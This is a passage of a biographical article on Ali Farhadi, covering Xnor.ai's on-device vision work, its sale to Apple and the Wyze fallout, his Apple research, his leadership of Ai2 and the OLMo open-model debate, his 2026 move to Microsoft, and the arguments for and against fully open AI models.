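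In February 2019 the company also demonstrated a camera that recognised people and objects and was powered by a small solar panel, with no battery. It could send a text message about what it had detected while keeping the images on the device. Sophie Lebrecht, an Xnor.ai vice president who later joined Farhadi at Ai2, suggested using it to help prevent forest fires. The device used 5 millijoules each time it ran the network on an image, according to VentureBeat (2019).

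In *Xnor.ai Unveils First Battery-free, Solar AI Technology* (2019), the company claimed that a device could check for objects every second for 32 years on one coin-cell battery. This can't refer to the hardware that VentureBeat described, a camera on a reprogrammable chip. A common coin cell stores about 2,400 joules. At 5 millijoules per detection, that is enough for 480,000 detections, or five and a half days at one a second. Lasting 32 years would mean about a billion detections at about 2.4 microjoules each, which fits the company's estimate of a few microjoules per detection for a custom-made chip. The company also claimed to have preserved state-of-the-art accuracy but gave no figures, which would have been useful given the accuracy losses in the 2016 paper.

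The best-known customer was Wyze, a maker of low-cost home security cameras. Ordinary motion detection sends an alert when a tree blows in the wind. In July 2019, Wyze gave owners of the Wyze Cam v2 and Wyze Cam Pan a software update that used Xnor.ai's technology to recognise people (Wyze, 2019). Wyze paid up front to lease the software and had no server bills afterwards, so it could offer the feature for free.

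There is little evidence of how well the person detection worked. One owner wrote on Wyze's forum that three of their cameras noticed people only about 30% of the time and a fourth had never detected anyone, but others were happy with it. The privacy benefit was also limited in practice because some owners chose to submit clips from their homes to help improve the software. One of them asked whether Xnor.ai would keep the videos.

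### The sale and Wyze's customers

GeekWire reported on 15 January 2020 that Apple had bought Xnor.ai for about $200 million. The price came from anonymous sources and remains an estimate. There was firmer evidence for the purchase itself, including a merger filing in Delaware dated 8 January and an office in the middle of a move. Apple gave only its standard reply, that it buys smaller companies from time to time and generally does not discuss its plans. Xnor.ai reportedly had more than 70 employees by then. If the estimate is right, Apple paid almost 14 times what investors had put in.

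Two months earlier, in November 2019, Wyze had told customers in *An update regarding Person Detection* that Xnor.ai had ended their agreement and that Wyze would have to remove person detection in January. Xnor.ai gave no reason, and the agreement allowed it to leave at any moment without one. The timing suggests a connection with the sale, but MacRumors' *Apple's Acquisition of AI Company Leaves Wyze Cameras Without People Detection* (2020) noted that nobody outside the companies knew whether a deal was already under way in November.

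Wyze emailed 1.3 million people to promise a replacement that would also be free, even if it had to run on servers. By July 2020 it was testing one, but it admitted in its *Person Detection Update* (2020) that it had badly underestimated the monthly server costs and could not absorb them and stay in business. It decided to let anyone with an account from before 26 November 2019 name their own price, including zero, while newer customers would need a subscription.

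This is probably the clearest evidence for Xnor.ai's claim about cost, because the same company offered the same feature on the camera and on servers. When customers asked why the new version did not run on the camera, Wyze replied that this was hard to do with so little computing power. Wyze also saw an advantage in servers, where it could improve the software more often. But its arrangement had a weakness. Customers lost a program that ran on their own hardware because a supplier they had no contract with withdrew.

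### Project Maven

Later in January 2020, Nick Wingfield and Ashley Gold reported in The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition* that Xnor.ai had also been involved in Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse images from military drones. Apple ended the work after buying the company. Google had earlier withdrawn from Maven after thousands of its employees protested.

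The report relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said Xnor.ai had worked alongside another start-up, Clarifai, according to GeekWire. GeekWire's summary contains no comment from Farhadi or anyone else at Xnor.ai. The account is plausible because the company specialised in finding objects in images, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence. If it is accurate, Farhadi's company worked on the kind of application that the 2018 YOLOv3 paper, which he co-authored, had warned about.

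### Apple, 2020 to 2023

Farhadi spent about three and a half years at Apple. His job title there is undocumented. AI2 wrote in 2023 that he had led Apple's "next generation Machine Learning efforts", which could describe a small research group or a large division. GeekWire wrote that he "led Apple's machine learning initiatives", which is too broad if it means all of them, because John Giannandrea headed machine learning and AI strategy at Apple, as 9to5Mac pointed out in *Apple’s ‘next-gen machine learning’ leader departs for AI non-profit*. Rastegari, who also moved to Apple, gives his own position in *Mohammad Rastegari* as senior technical manager in its AI and machine learning organisation.

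Farhadi's papers are better evidence of what he worked on. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, listed him, Rastegari and two others at Apple. The lead author, Mitchell Wortsman, was a University of Washington researcher who did the work as an Apple intern. The paper starts from an odd fact about neural networks. If researchers train two networks separately and average their weights, the result is usually no better than an untrained network, even when both originals work well. Wortsman and colleagues found a way to train a whole line of working networks at once:

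1. The program starts with two random sets of weights, which are the two ends of the line.
2. For each batch of training images, it picks a random position t between 0 and 1 and builds a network with weights (1 − t) × first end + t × second end.
3. It measures that network's error and corrects both ends in proportion. At t = 0.25, the first end gets three quarters of the correction and the second end a quarter.
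4. It adds a penalty if the two ends become too similar, so that networks far apart on the line make different mistakes.

Training the whole line of networks took about as much computation as training one network. Networks along much of the line were at least as accurate as a normally trained one, and the network at the midpoint did especially well. Combining the predictions of two networks from the line worked almost as well as combining those of two networks trained separately.

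A second paper from that year applied the idea to small devices. A phone has less computing power to spare when its battery is low or other apps are busy, but a compressed network normally has one fixed size. In *LCS*, Nunez, Horton and colleagues (2021) trained a continuous range of networks, from very accurate to very efficient, so that a device could switch between them without retraining as conditions changed. They reported that the uncompressed networks were about as accurate as standard ones, and that accuracy stayed high with more than 90% of the weights set to zero. Five of the six authors, including Farhadi and Rastegari, gave Apple addresses. The problem resembled the one Xnor.ai had worked on, though the method no longer depended on binary weights.

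He also kept publishing with colleagues at Ai2, including the 2022 paper on ProcTHOR.

It is unknown whether any of this reached Apple's customers. GeekWire predicted in 2020 that Xnor.ai's image recognition could become standard in iPhones, and MacRumors thought it might improve Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In *Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai*, Reisinger (2020) was more cautious about Siri. These were guesses, and Apple has not publicly credited a product to Farhadi or to the technology it bought.

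## Chief executive of Ai2 and departure for Microsoft

While Farhadi was still at Apple, Ai2 spent nearly a year looking for a chief executive. Oren Etzioni, whom Paul Allen had chosen to launch the institute, announced in 2022 that he would step down, though he stayed on the board. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, was interim chief executive. According to GeekWire, board members Ed Lazowska, Peter Lee and Bill Hilf took part in the search, which narrowed a list of more than 50 prospects to six. Ai2 announced on 20 June 2023 that it had chosen Farhadi, and he started on 31 July.

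Lazowska, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, called Farhadi the board's top choice and said the appointment would preserve Ai2's close ties with the university. In Ai2's press release, Lee, who was also a corporate vice president at Microsoft, praised Farhadi's experience as an executive, entrepreneur, academic and researcher.

Etzioni had told GeekWire that Ai2's funding for 2022 was $100 million, that more than 95% of it came from Allen's estate, and that the estate had committed to supporting Ai2 in perpetuity. Ai2 and the estate were working on a ten-year plan, on the assumption that both the estate's money and outside fundraising would grow. Ai2 did not mention the plan when it announced Farhadi's appointment.

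Ai2 had already announced OLMo (Open Language Model), the project that came to define his tenure, in its May 2023 newsletter, *Our new collaborative LM initiative, toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023). Lazowska described OLMo as something "a university can't do and a company won't do".

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces whole answers by repeating this. Developers differ in how much of a model they release.

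A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it text and get text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the hidden procedure in between may involve several models and extra processing, so a researcher can't be sure what produced an answer. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and records, so other people can retrace how its developers made it.

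The table applies these definitions to three models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of a model that outsiders can only send requests to. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 2 as open-weight and OLMo as fully open.

| | Claude 4 | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it text and get a reply | yes | yes | yes |
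| Download the weights | no | yes | yes |
| Get the training code | no | no | yes |
| Get the training data | no | no | yes |
| Get versions saved during training | no | no | yes |

The label "open source" is more contested. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition, asks for sufficiently detailed information about the training data but not necessarily all of the data. Farhadi set a stricter standard in a written statement to a US Senate forum held on 29 November 2023 (Schumer, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He called openness a spectrum but reserved "open" for models released in full, including their training data.

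Ai2 applied the same standard when OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025. OpenAI described the models' architecture in detail but withheld the training data, saying only that it focused on science and technical subjects, coding and general knowledge. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, welcomed the release but told GeekWire that meaningful progress also needed open data, training methods and intermediate versions.

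OLMo came out in February 2024. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes one model with about a billion weights and four with about seven billion. Farhadi was not an author, but Mitchell Wortsman, the former Apple intern, was. The training data came from Dolma, a public collection of 2.7 trillion tokens. About 82% of the tokens came from web pages and 13% from code, and the rest came from Reddit, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia.

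Suppose a model gives a wrong answer about a rare disease, and a researcher wants to know why. With Claude 4, the researcher can rephrase the question and compare the replies. With Llama 2, it is also possible to examine the calculations inside the network, but not what the network learned from. With OLMo, the researcher can:

1. search Dolma for documents that mention the disease
2. work out when the model read them, because the release contains enough information to reconstruct the order of the data
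3. test versions saved before and after that point, of which there are hundreds
4. remove the suspect documents and train the model again, given enough computing power.

Despite this openness, the seven-billion-weight OLMo performed nearly as well as the Llama 2 model of the same size, averaging 69.3% on eight standard tests compared with Llama 2's 70.5%. Both models were small, however. By January 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reported results competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but acknowledged that open models still trailed the best ones.

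### Farhadi's case for openness

Farhadi's premise is that outsiders can study and correct only what they can inspect. "We're pushing for a glass box," he told the New York Times in 2023, as quoted by Ai2 (2023). In a 2024 interview reported in Axios' *Allen Institute CEO*, he argued that models are hard to evaluate scientifically without real openness.

Farhadi gave an example to The AI Economy (2024), a technology newsletter. A model had scored so well on a test built by Ai2 that he thought the result impossible. He later learned that the developers had given the model part of the answer, deliberately or by mistake. Open training data lets people detect some leaks of this kind. When preparing OLMo's training data, for instance, Groeneveld and colleagues removed documents that contained paragraphs from one of their test collections, and anyone can check that they did.

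"Only" is too strong, though, because researchers can learn a lot from a closed model's answers, and a developer could show its data to selected auditors without publishing it. The claim holds best for work that needs the network's internals or training data, such as research on what models memorise.

The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases its own open models. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block an abusive user. Once people have downloaded a model, they can train it further to remove its safeguards and share the result, and the developer can't see them do it. Even well-meant further training can weaken the safeguards.

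In the Axios interview, Farhadi replied by asking whether, if a "hypothetical threat" appeared, people would prefer that only a handful of experts could fix it or that millions could. This is a good argument about finding flaws and working out repairs. It is much weaker on getting those repairs into use, because someone who wants to misuse their own copy of a model will not install them. Tse and colleagues note that a company that hosts a model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas people who run their own copies have to choose to install the fix.

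Farhadi told the Senate that, when possible, Ai2 released models under a licence that restricted their use. However, Ai2 released OLMo under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Farhadi later told The AI Economy that telling people not to misuse a model would not make it safer.

The objection matters more for some models than for others. Tse and colleagues think that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying them takes a lot of computing power and skill. They also list substantial benefits of openness, including for safety research. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case, with developers releasing more capable models only after showing that release is safe. Farhadi told the Senate that "closed and safe are not synonyms", which is true but doesn't show that a given open release is safe.

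Farhadi argues that AI developed quickly because researchers built on one another's published work. In February 2025 he told the Associated Press that the closed nature of the field was the biggest threat to AI innovation (O'Brien, 2025). He had explained in a 2023 talk, Madrona's *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi*, that when a company releases a model but not the method behind it, other groups run hundreds of expensive experiments to rediscover the method. These experiments also use a lot of energy and water.

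Also in February 2025, he told GeekWire that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek was "a proof point that open source will win". GeekWire reported that elements of DeepSeek's approach followed earlier work at Ai2, including a method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, and that Ai2 was learning from DeepSeek in turn. But *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* classifies DeepSeek's R1 model as open-weight, and Farhadi told the Associated Press that open-weight models "aren't open source". DeepSeek's success is better evidence for releasing weights and publishing methods than for the full openness he was defending. Closed development has not obviously stalled the field either, since *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones within a few months, which means the closed ones had been ahead.

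Openness also does not give researchers the computing power to train models. Groeneveld and colleagues trained OLMo on two clusters, one with 216 NVIDIA graphics processors and another with up to 1,024 from AMD. Anyone can copy their recipe, but few research groups have such machines. In his Senate statement, Farhadi asked for public investment in computing, data and evaluation, which largely concedes that openness is not enough. He also expected training to become cheaper. He told The AI Economy that Molmo, Ai2's family of models that handle images and text, was trained on 600,000 to 700,000 images, while competitors had used about six billion image-text pairs.

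When the Associated Press asked why so few companies share their training data, Farhadi suggested that some of it was questionable and that companies saw it as their most valuable property. In his Senate statement, he added that the law discourages disclosure, because publishing the data makes it easier for people to find their own work in it and allege copyright infringement. Ai2's position was that training on copyrighted material was, at minimum, fair use.

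The argument about trust is less developed. Farhadi told Axios that the industry had broken trust with the public by deploying AI "prematurely at scale". He thought companies could not regain that trust until they understood how their models produced a particular output, and that this required giving researchers full access to the data. Axios' report includes no survey or other measure of trust. Few members of the public will search trillions of tokens, so openness would have to build their trust indirectly, through experts they believe. An open release is also the hardest kind of deployment to undo, which matters if the original mistake was deploying too early. Farhadi has no recorded reply to that point. The closest is his call in the Senate statement for better public education about AI.

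Farhadi saw safety mainly as a technical problem. He told The AI Economy that "there should be regulations", but that rules could not make developers do what nobody yet knew how to do, such as reliably removing something a model had learned. He considered a bad policy much worse than none. In his Senate statement, he said it was too early to regulate explainability because researchers did not yet know why AI systems make the decisions they do.

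### His tenure in figures

Farhadi told The AI Economy that Ai2 had spent its first decade proving itself as a research institute and would now do "fewer but bigger things". Its priorities in 2024 were open models, a research assistant for scientists, and tools for conservation and climate work. In February 2025, Ai2 released an iPhone app that ran one of its language models offline, much like the on-device AI he had worked on at Xnor.ai.

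When he left Ai2, Farhadi counted more than 300 models and artifacts with more than 33 million downloads, according to GeekWire. That averages about 110,000 each. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because one group can download the same model many times.

The largest project was a five-year, $152 million initiative to build open models for scientific research, backed by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia. It gave Ai2 major supporters outside the Allen organisations, but it averages about $30 million a year, less than a third of Ai2's budget in 2022.

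### The departure in March 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that Farhadi was stepping down as chief executive. His last day was 13 March, and he also left the board. Hilf, by then the board's chair, told GeekWire that they had been discussing the change for about six months.

Hilf attributed Farhadi's departure to the cost of very large models. Farhadi wanted to do research at a scale where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was a good use of philanthropic money. Hilf called such work "really hard to do" inside a nonprofit. He also told GeekWire that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

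Later that month, GeekWire reported a further reason, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the situation. Ai2's main backer was now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. The sources said the fund was replacing its general annual support with money for specific proposals, and was likely to favour practical applications over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund responded that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategy.

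Both accounts could be true, since Hilf explained why Ai2 could not match the companies' spending, and GeekWire's sources explained why even its existing work on models might be at risk after 2026. The fund's published response neither confirmed nor denied the move to proposals. That move would not necessarily break the estate's earlier commitment, because supporting Ai2 in perpetuity does not mean supporting every kind of research it does. The claim about the fund's future preferences still rests on anonymous sources.

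Three senior colleagues also went to Microsoft: Hajishirzi; Ranjay Krishna, who had led the development of Molmo; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer. Hajishirzi's exit was a particular loss because she was also a lead researcher on the NSF and Nvidia project. Clark became interim chief executive for the second time and promised to continue that work.

Clark still had the interim title in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Newsletter archive*, and none of the newsletter's headlines up to November announced a permanent successor. The institute has taken on more applied work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reported that in November Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to adapt one of Google's weather models for climate projections up to 50 years ahead and make the result open source. But Ai2 still makes fully open language models. On 1 December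 it released an AI research agent with four billion weights, along with its code and data, according to its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. A model of that size costs far less to train than the very large ones Hilf discussed.

### Microsoft

Farhadi and his colleagues joined the organisation led by Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. Suleyman had just stopped overseeing the company's consumer Copilot products to concentrate on its Superintelligence team. Microsoft wanted its own frontier models, which are among the most capable available, to depend less on OpenAI. By August 2026 Farhadi was corporate vice president of AI and head of the Superintelligence team, according to GeekWire.

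Farhadi doesn't describe the team's ambition in the terms its name suggests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2024, he called the term "marketing jargon" and joked that any student of his who used it would graduate six months late. When GeekWire asked him about AGI in August 2026, he replied, "I don't understand what that means."

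In 2024 Farhadi predicted that there would be a huge number of models, each good at certain things, and doubted that one model could do everything well enough to rely on. At Microsoft his team builds both general and specialised models, including a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, based on the clinic's data. He told GeekWire that a model which does a job equally well or better at a fraction of the cost is "a no-brainer". He expected companies to compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and large-scale deployment, and less on building ever larger models to win benchmarks.

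Farhadi's new job differs from his old one most in openness. He told GeekWire that he was still "a big advocate of open source", but Microsoft has not opened its frontier models, and GeekWire saw no sign that it would do so soon. He did not rule it out, but said that the industry had changed, with more credible Western open-source models and businesses forming around them. That may make a release from Microsoft less necessary, but Farhadi had earlier argued that outsiders need to inspect the models people rely on, and they still cannot inspect Microsoft's frontier models in this way. His team also promises customers that their data and ways of working will stay private. The reasons are obvious for a hospital's records, but outsiders will not be able to study the training data of a model built for such a customer as they can OLMo's.

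In September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a research group of about 50 people, into Microsoft AI. John Langford, who had helped found the group, objected. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), he wrote that Microsoft AI's leaders from Inflection, Suleyman's previous company, believed in scaling (making models bigger) and were "aggressively not research". Farhadi did not come from Inflection, and in his August remarks he put less weight on model size. Microsoft Research maintained that AI Frontiers would continue its work under the new structure, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026).
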